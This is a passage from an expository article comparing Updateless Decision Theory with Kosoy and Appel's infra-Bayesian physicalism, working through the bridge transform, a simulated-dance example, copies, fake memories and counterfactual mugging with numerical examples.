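Under the new transform, a program counts as not running unless the hypothesis implies that it must be. If the lamp has nothing to do with the program, the agent that wants the program not to run has an expected loss of 0 instead of 10, so it now has a reason to disconnect the lamp. A selfish agent can also care about all its lives, not just the best one.

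The drawback is that learning more can make a program count as running. Suppose the lamp is still disconnected and the agent adopts a narrower hypothesis, in which the program certainly returns 1. No other output is possible now, so α = {1} and the program counts as realized. The agent's loss rises from 0 to 10, although the lamp has not changed. Under the original transform, narrowing a hypothesis can never raise the worst expected loss.

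Kosoy and Appel's 2021 discussion suggests a partial defense. An agent that has learned an output is itself part of the physical world, so the output now makes a physical difference, if only in the agent's memory. This defense is weaker for the speck of dust. A hypothesis that leaves out the dust may imply that the program certainly isn't running, while a more detailed version of the same hypothesis implies that it certainly is. The agent would have been confident and wrong only because its description was coarse.

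### What an IBP agent can learn

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle was partly right, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. This limits what anyone can prove about the agent's performance under either transform.

The 2021 theory included no such proofs. Kosoy described to Filan the simplest kind that she and Appel had in mind. If an agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, with almost no loss, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for a calculation it can run with no loss. In 2025, Ogren still called the lack of a learning theory the biggest hole in IBP.

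The difficulty with experiments is that some are traps, which do permanent damage before the agent can learn from them. Kosoy has therefore proposed judging an agent by what it learns about mathematics. The proposed agent has three parts:

- A simulator runs any program it receives and reports the result.
- A learner chooses which programs to run during training, and then writes a program of its own.
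- A controller runs the learner's program and deals with the outside world.

The agent's loss, averaged over training times up to some limit N, may exceed the best achievable loss by only a small amount that shrinks toward zero as N grows. The agent also has to choose some of its experiments at random. Because it plans for the worst case, it must allow for a program that misbehaves in exactly the cases it was going to test, and random choices make those cases unpredictable.

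The criterion ignores the side effects of running programs on the simulator, because an agent that took them into account couldn't experiment freely. This is an awkward exception for a theory in which losses depend on which programs the universe runs. If the learner simulates a suffering person to find out what that person would do, the suffering doesn't count against it. Kosoy suggests that the agent could modify itself to be safer, but this would probably require a carefully chosen prior.

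Kosoy also expects this kind of agent to handle repeated muggings over mathematical facts better than UDT does. The agent would keep paying if Omega used a new digit of pi every week, but would eventually stop if Omega kept using the same digit. This matches the doubts that Demski expects people to have by the hundredth week. Kosoy hasn't worked out exactly what makes a digit count as new.

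## How the two frameworks differ on the same cases

Kosoy worked on UDT before developing infra-Bayesianism. Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) keeps some of UDT's ideas and replaces others. The differences are clearest when both kinds of agent face the same choice.

### From Dai's theory to Kosoy and Appel's

In 2015, Kosoy took Dai's suggestion that an agent might care about all mathematical structures and asked what its utility function could look like. The second of her two posts that year, written under the name Squark, left unsolved how an agent can know where its own experience fits into a physical theory's description of the universe. She planned to handle this with an approximation that separates the agent from the rest of the universe. IBP instead drops this separation, and the agent looks for its own program in the physical world.

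Kosoy and Appel acknowledge only a limited influence from UDT. To evaluate a policy, they start with UDT's method of supposing that the agent's program implements the policy, and then modify it. They also point out that modal decision theory, the family that includes modal UDT, already assumed that an agent knows its own source code. Kosoy told Filan that IBP is updateless because the agent chooses its policy in advance. An earlier AXRP interview (2021) introduced infra-Bayesianism as a change to Bayesian decision theory that helps when the environment can simulate what the agent will do.

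The sets of distributions come instead from imprecise probability theory, which economists and decision theorists developed. Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent rule for updating.

The most obvious similarity between the theories is that both attach value to computations. Kosoy and Appel arrive at this because a loss defined on physical states fails when each hypothesis describes physics in its own terms. They don't present it as something they took from Dai, who started from the idea that the universe itself can be treated as a program.

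IBP's main target is agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses divide the world into an agent and an environment, rather than UDT, which has no such division. One participant in the forum discussions pointed out that if a Game of Life universe eventually evolves a structure logically equivalent to the agent's source code, the agent's decision already covers that structure.

### A program that simulates a dance

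Suppose an agent values a dance, and program D simulates one. The agent could build a computer to run D in its own world, which program W computes:

```
D():  simulate two dancers for ten minutes
      return "left" or "right", the side where they finish

W():  if S("workshop") == "build":
          build a computer and run D() on it
```

For a UDT agent, let the dance be worth 10 and let the computer cost 2. The agent's choice depends on where its utility function looks for the dance:

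| What the utility function counts | Build | Don't build |
|---|---|---|
| The history of D, as a program on the list | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 |
| A dance inside the history of W | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 |

In the first row, D has the same history whatever the agent does, just as the digits of pi are the same whether or not anyone calculates them. The agent gets its dance without building the computer, so building it only lowers its utility by 2. In the second row, the agent has a good reason to build the computer, but someone has to write a utility function that can locate D inside the trace of W.

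The utility function in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* suggests a way around this. As with the gliders on a laptop, long programs on its list compute our universe and print the dance. The agent affects what those programs print, so it has a reason to build even if its utility function does not evaluate anything inside W. D is much shorter and has far more weight, but it cancels out because it contributes the same amount to every policy.

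For an IBP agent, let the loss be 10 if D is unrealized and 0 if it is realized, ignoring the cost of the computer. The agent knows nothing about which side the dancers will finish on. If it builds the computer, the screen will show the right answer 95% of the time, whichever answer that is. The total variation distance between the two cases is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so D is unrealized with probability at most 0.1, and the worst expected loss is 1. If the agent doesn't build the computer, nothing it knows about depends on D, and the worst expected loss is 10, so it builds the computer. The agent's hypothesis already links the screen to what D returns, so nobody has to locate D inside a trace.

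This works only while the agent is uncertain about D. Kosoy and Appel show that if a hypothesis asserts a fact about computations, the physical world always counts as containing that fact. So if the agent proves that the dancers finish on the left, D is realized without a computer, and the agent loses its reason to build one. A shortcut that predicts the last position without working through the dance would have the same effect.

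A designer who cares about the whole dance, not just where it ends, should therefore use programs that return the dancers' positions at every moment. Output utilities in UDT need the same fix. IBP makes it easier to say that a computation should happen in the physical world, but the designer still has to choose the right computation.

### What the physical variable does

In UDT, physics is one of the programs. If the screen in W depends on D, it is because the code of W runs D, and the agent has to use its mathematical intuition to work out the consequences. In IBP, physics is a separate variable, Φ, and each hypothesis must specify how Φ and the computations are related. Kosoy told Filan that the prior should include all sorts of relations between them, and that the agent's evidence then favors some over others.

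A reader asked Kosoy what Φ adds, and how using it differs from having only a prior over computational universes. The reader suspected that Φ adds little, because the main difficulty seemed to be deciding which computational universes are consistent with what the agent values.

Kosoy replied that such a prior wouldn't be enough, because the loss and the counterfactuals also depend on α, the set of computational universes that are physically indistinguishable. In the dance example, a computational universe specifies what D returns, which is the same whether or not anyone builds the computer. An agent with beliefs only about computational universes would therefore have no reason to build it, like the UDT agent in the first row of the table.

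Kosoy doesn't have the agent start with a prior over pairs of γ and α because Φ is useful for choosing a prior. But she conceded that a simplicity prior directly on the pairs might do about as well if the bridge transform had to leave every hypothesis unchanged. This is plausible because applying the transform again, with α as the physical state, gives the same information about which programs are realized.

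The reader was therefore partly right. IBP needs some record of which computations make a physical difference, but α provides that record, and Φ may only be a convenient way to get sensible beliefs about α. Ogren's later definition of a hypothesis, which starts with pairs of γ and α, supports this interpretation.

### Why ordinary probabilities don't work in IBP

Dai's mathematical intuition gives each combination of histories a single probability, while an IBP agent has a set of contributions. When a reader asked whether IBP could use ordinary probabilities too, Kosoy answered that it couldn't, because the bridge transform would then degenerate and more or less all programs would count as always running.

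We can check this with D when there is no computer. Suppose the agent has a single distribution, in which "left" and "right" each have probability 1/2. A contribution in the bridge transform gives some weight to each of three cases:

- a is the weight on D returning "left" and being realized.
- b is the weight on D returning "right" and being realized.
- u is the weight on D being unrealized.

The transform's test lets us change the output of D wherever D is unrealized. If we change it to "left", the total weight on "left" becomes a + u, which can't exceed 1/2. If we change it to "right", b + u can't exceed 1/2 either. Adding these together gives

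a + b + 2u ≤ 1.

In a full probability distribution, a + b + u = 1, so u has to be 0, and D counts as realized although nobody has built anything. Contributions that add up to less than 1 still allow u to be as high as 1/2. If the agent's set had contained every distribution over the two outputs, u could have been 1. Kosoy's own example is the sum 2 + 2, which the universe always counts as running because there is no uncertainty about the result.

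Suppositions about the agent's own behavior also go wrong. To evaluate a policy, an IBP agent discards the probability it assigned to other policies. Suppose a single distribution gives probability 0.9 to policy f, with an expected loss of 5, and probability 0.1 to policy g, with an expected loss of 8. Then f scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and g scores 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The agent prefers g, the worse policy, because it didn't expect to follow g. A policy with probability 0 would score 0, the best possible score, which Kosoy calls "Nirvana". Similarly, in modal UDT, an action that the agent provably won't take provably leads to the best outcome.

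Neither failure refutes Dai's formula, because UDT doesn't need to determine which programs are running, and its probabilities M(f, E) add up to 1 separately for each policy f, so an unlikely policy gets no advantage. But a Bayesian version of IBP would end up close to the UDT agent that has D on its list, which treats every program as having a history whether or not anyone runs it. A UDT agent with ordinary probabilities therefore can't simply borrow the bridge transform to distinguish dances that take place from those that someone could merely calculate. Its utility function has to make that distinction using the traces of world programs, whereas IBP builds the distinction into the theory but requires the agent to plan for the worst case.

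### How copies count

Suppose the agent builds a second computer and runs D again. A UDT utility function can count two dances, or one, or only the dance in the east wing. Dai has said that UDT also lets an agent care more about some of its own copies than others, as long as the weights are fixed from the start and don't change with what the agent observes. For an IBP agent, a second run of the same dance adds no value, although a second computer could be a useful backup if the first one might fail.

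This affects how the agents bet. A fair coin determines whether there will be one copy of the agent or ten identical ones:

| | Heads: 1 copy | Tails: 10 copies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total winnings of all copies | −$0.60 | 10 × $0.40 = $4.00 | $1.70 |
| Winnings counted once | −$0.60 | $0.40 | −$0.10 |

Each copy can pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if the coin landed tails. A UDT agent that adds up the copies' winnings buys the ticket, and one that counts the winnings once refuses. Dai notes that UDT thus turns disagreements about how to reason from one's own existence into differences in preference, though he isn't sure this is right. IBP leaves less room for this choice because it counts identical copies once. If the copies go on to have identical experiences, an IBP agent that simply wants more money refuses the ticket.

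Neither theory can represent someone who cares about this copy of themselves rather than an identical one. Kosoy thinks such a preference is irrational because the copies would do better if they committed in advance to caring about each other. She compares it to impatience that makes a person's present and future selves disagree. Dai also thinks an agent able to modify itself would have an incentive to drop such preferences.

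### What each theory lets an agent want

UDT puts almost no restrictions on the utility function. An agent that hates the dance can give it a utility of −10 and refuse to build the computer. An agent using the original version of IBP can't act on this dislike, because it can never rule out that D is already running. The conservative bridge transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this restriction.

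IBP rules out two other kinds of preference. Dai's agent can want an apple in the world where a coin landed heads and an orange in the world where it landed tails, purely for variety. An IBP agent can't have a preference about the combination, because its loss function scores each possible world separately and the agent then averages over the coin. An IBP agent also can't want a dance only in a universe with classical physics, whereas a UDT agent can if different programs on its list have different physics.

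| | UDT | IBP |
|---|---|---|
| What has value | The histories or outputs of listed programs | What computations return, and which of them the universe realizes |
| Physics | One or more of the programs | A separate variable, linked to computations by each hypothesis |
| Uncertainty about outputs | One probability for each combination of histories | A set of contributions, judged by the worst case |
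| Identical copies | The utility function decides | They count once |
| Restrictions on preferences | Fixed in advance, so they can't refer to "me" or "now" | No direct reference to physics; in the original version, running more programs can't make things worse |

### Fake memories

The theories also disagree about which of its own outputs an agent should consider. A UDT agent considers what it would return on every possible input, in every program that runs it. *Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes this as "You're all your copies at once."

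Suppose a door opens if the agent presses the correct button, red or blue. The agent remembers testing the buttons yesterday and finding that red works. In a program with weight 0.99, the test really happened, and opening the door is worth 10. In another, with weight 0.01, a prankster has just switched on a copy of the agent with a false memory of the test, and rewards it with 5,000 if it presses blue. Under UDT, pressing red is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and pressing blue is worth 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, so the agent presses blue. If a second prankster gives a copy a false memory that blue works and the same reward for pressing red, the agent will never press the button it remembers working.

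Kosoy and Appel reject UDT's rule because an agent must trust its own memory to learn, and nobody can guarantee that it learns if it is also responsible for copies with fake memories. Under their alternative, an agent is responsible for its output on a history only if the universe realized its program's output at every earlier point in that history, and those outputs match the actions it remembers. The prankster ran the copy only for the final moment, so an IBP agent treats what that copy does as an outside event and presses red.

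Kosoy explained to Filan that the continuity is logical, not physical. An agent can sleep or go under anesthesia, as long as its observations and actions resume where they stopped. A history doesn't count if it contains an action the agent wouldn't have taken, or if the agent's computer has returned a false result. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. Their one supporting result was that it depends only on what a policy does in histories the policy could lead to.

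A defender of UDT could reply that the prior is at fault, since the agent shouldn't have given pranksters like these a weight of 0.01 if they don't deserve it. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* examines a condition it calls Learning-UDT. For each stage of its learning, the agent must eventually behave as if it had started with the beliefs it had at that stage. An agent following ordinary UDT can satisfy this only if its prior limits how much one possible world can reward behavior in another. The post's imaginary critic objects that reality may contain no such limit, in which case we would be telling the agent to believe something false. IBP doesn't need this assumption about the world, because it limits what the agent is responsible for.

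In counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega is a perfect predictor and asks for the $100 immediately after the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, Omega predicts the agent's choice by simulating it on its real past followed by the news that the coin landed heads. Every earlier moment in that history really happened, so the IBP agent is responsible for what the simulated copy does. If we measure the agent's loss as how far its balance falls short of $10,100, the best possible result, paying has an expected loss of (10,100 + 0)/2 = 5,050 and refusing has an expected loss of 10,000. The IBP agent therefore pays, as a UDT agent does.

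This assumes a loss function that ignores what happens to the simulated copy. A selfish IBP agent might also count the copy's experiences as its own. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this may not matter if Omega switches off the simulation afterwards, because the selfish loss depends only on the copy that does best.

Now suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega waits a week before asking for the money. If it lands tails, Omega makes up the agent's memories of that week and simulates only the final decision. The IBP agent is no longer responsible for that copy, and in the worst case the copy refuses to pay no matter which policy the agent chooses. The loss in the tails case is then 10,000 under either policy. Paying has an expected loss of (10,100 + 10,000)/2 = 10,050, while refusing has an expected loss of 10,000, so the IBP agent refuses. A UDT agent still pays, and its expected balance before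 the flip is $5,050, compared with $100 for the IBP agent.

A UDT defender can fairly say that the two muggings offer the same bargain and that only Omega's method of prediction has changed. The IBP agent would do better if, before the flip, it handed the decision to a simple machine that always pays. A defender of IBP can reply that an agent that took responsibility for made-up weeks would have to let them influence everything it does, including its actions after weeks that really happened.

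Kosoy gives a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the two frameworks differ. The agent presses button A or button B before facing the two boxes. Omega fills the second box only if the agent would take that box alone whichever button it pressed. A UDT agent takes only the second box. An IBP agent that presses A may take both, because it regards a copy that remembers pressing B as "not really me" and doesn't expect to control what that copy does.
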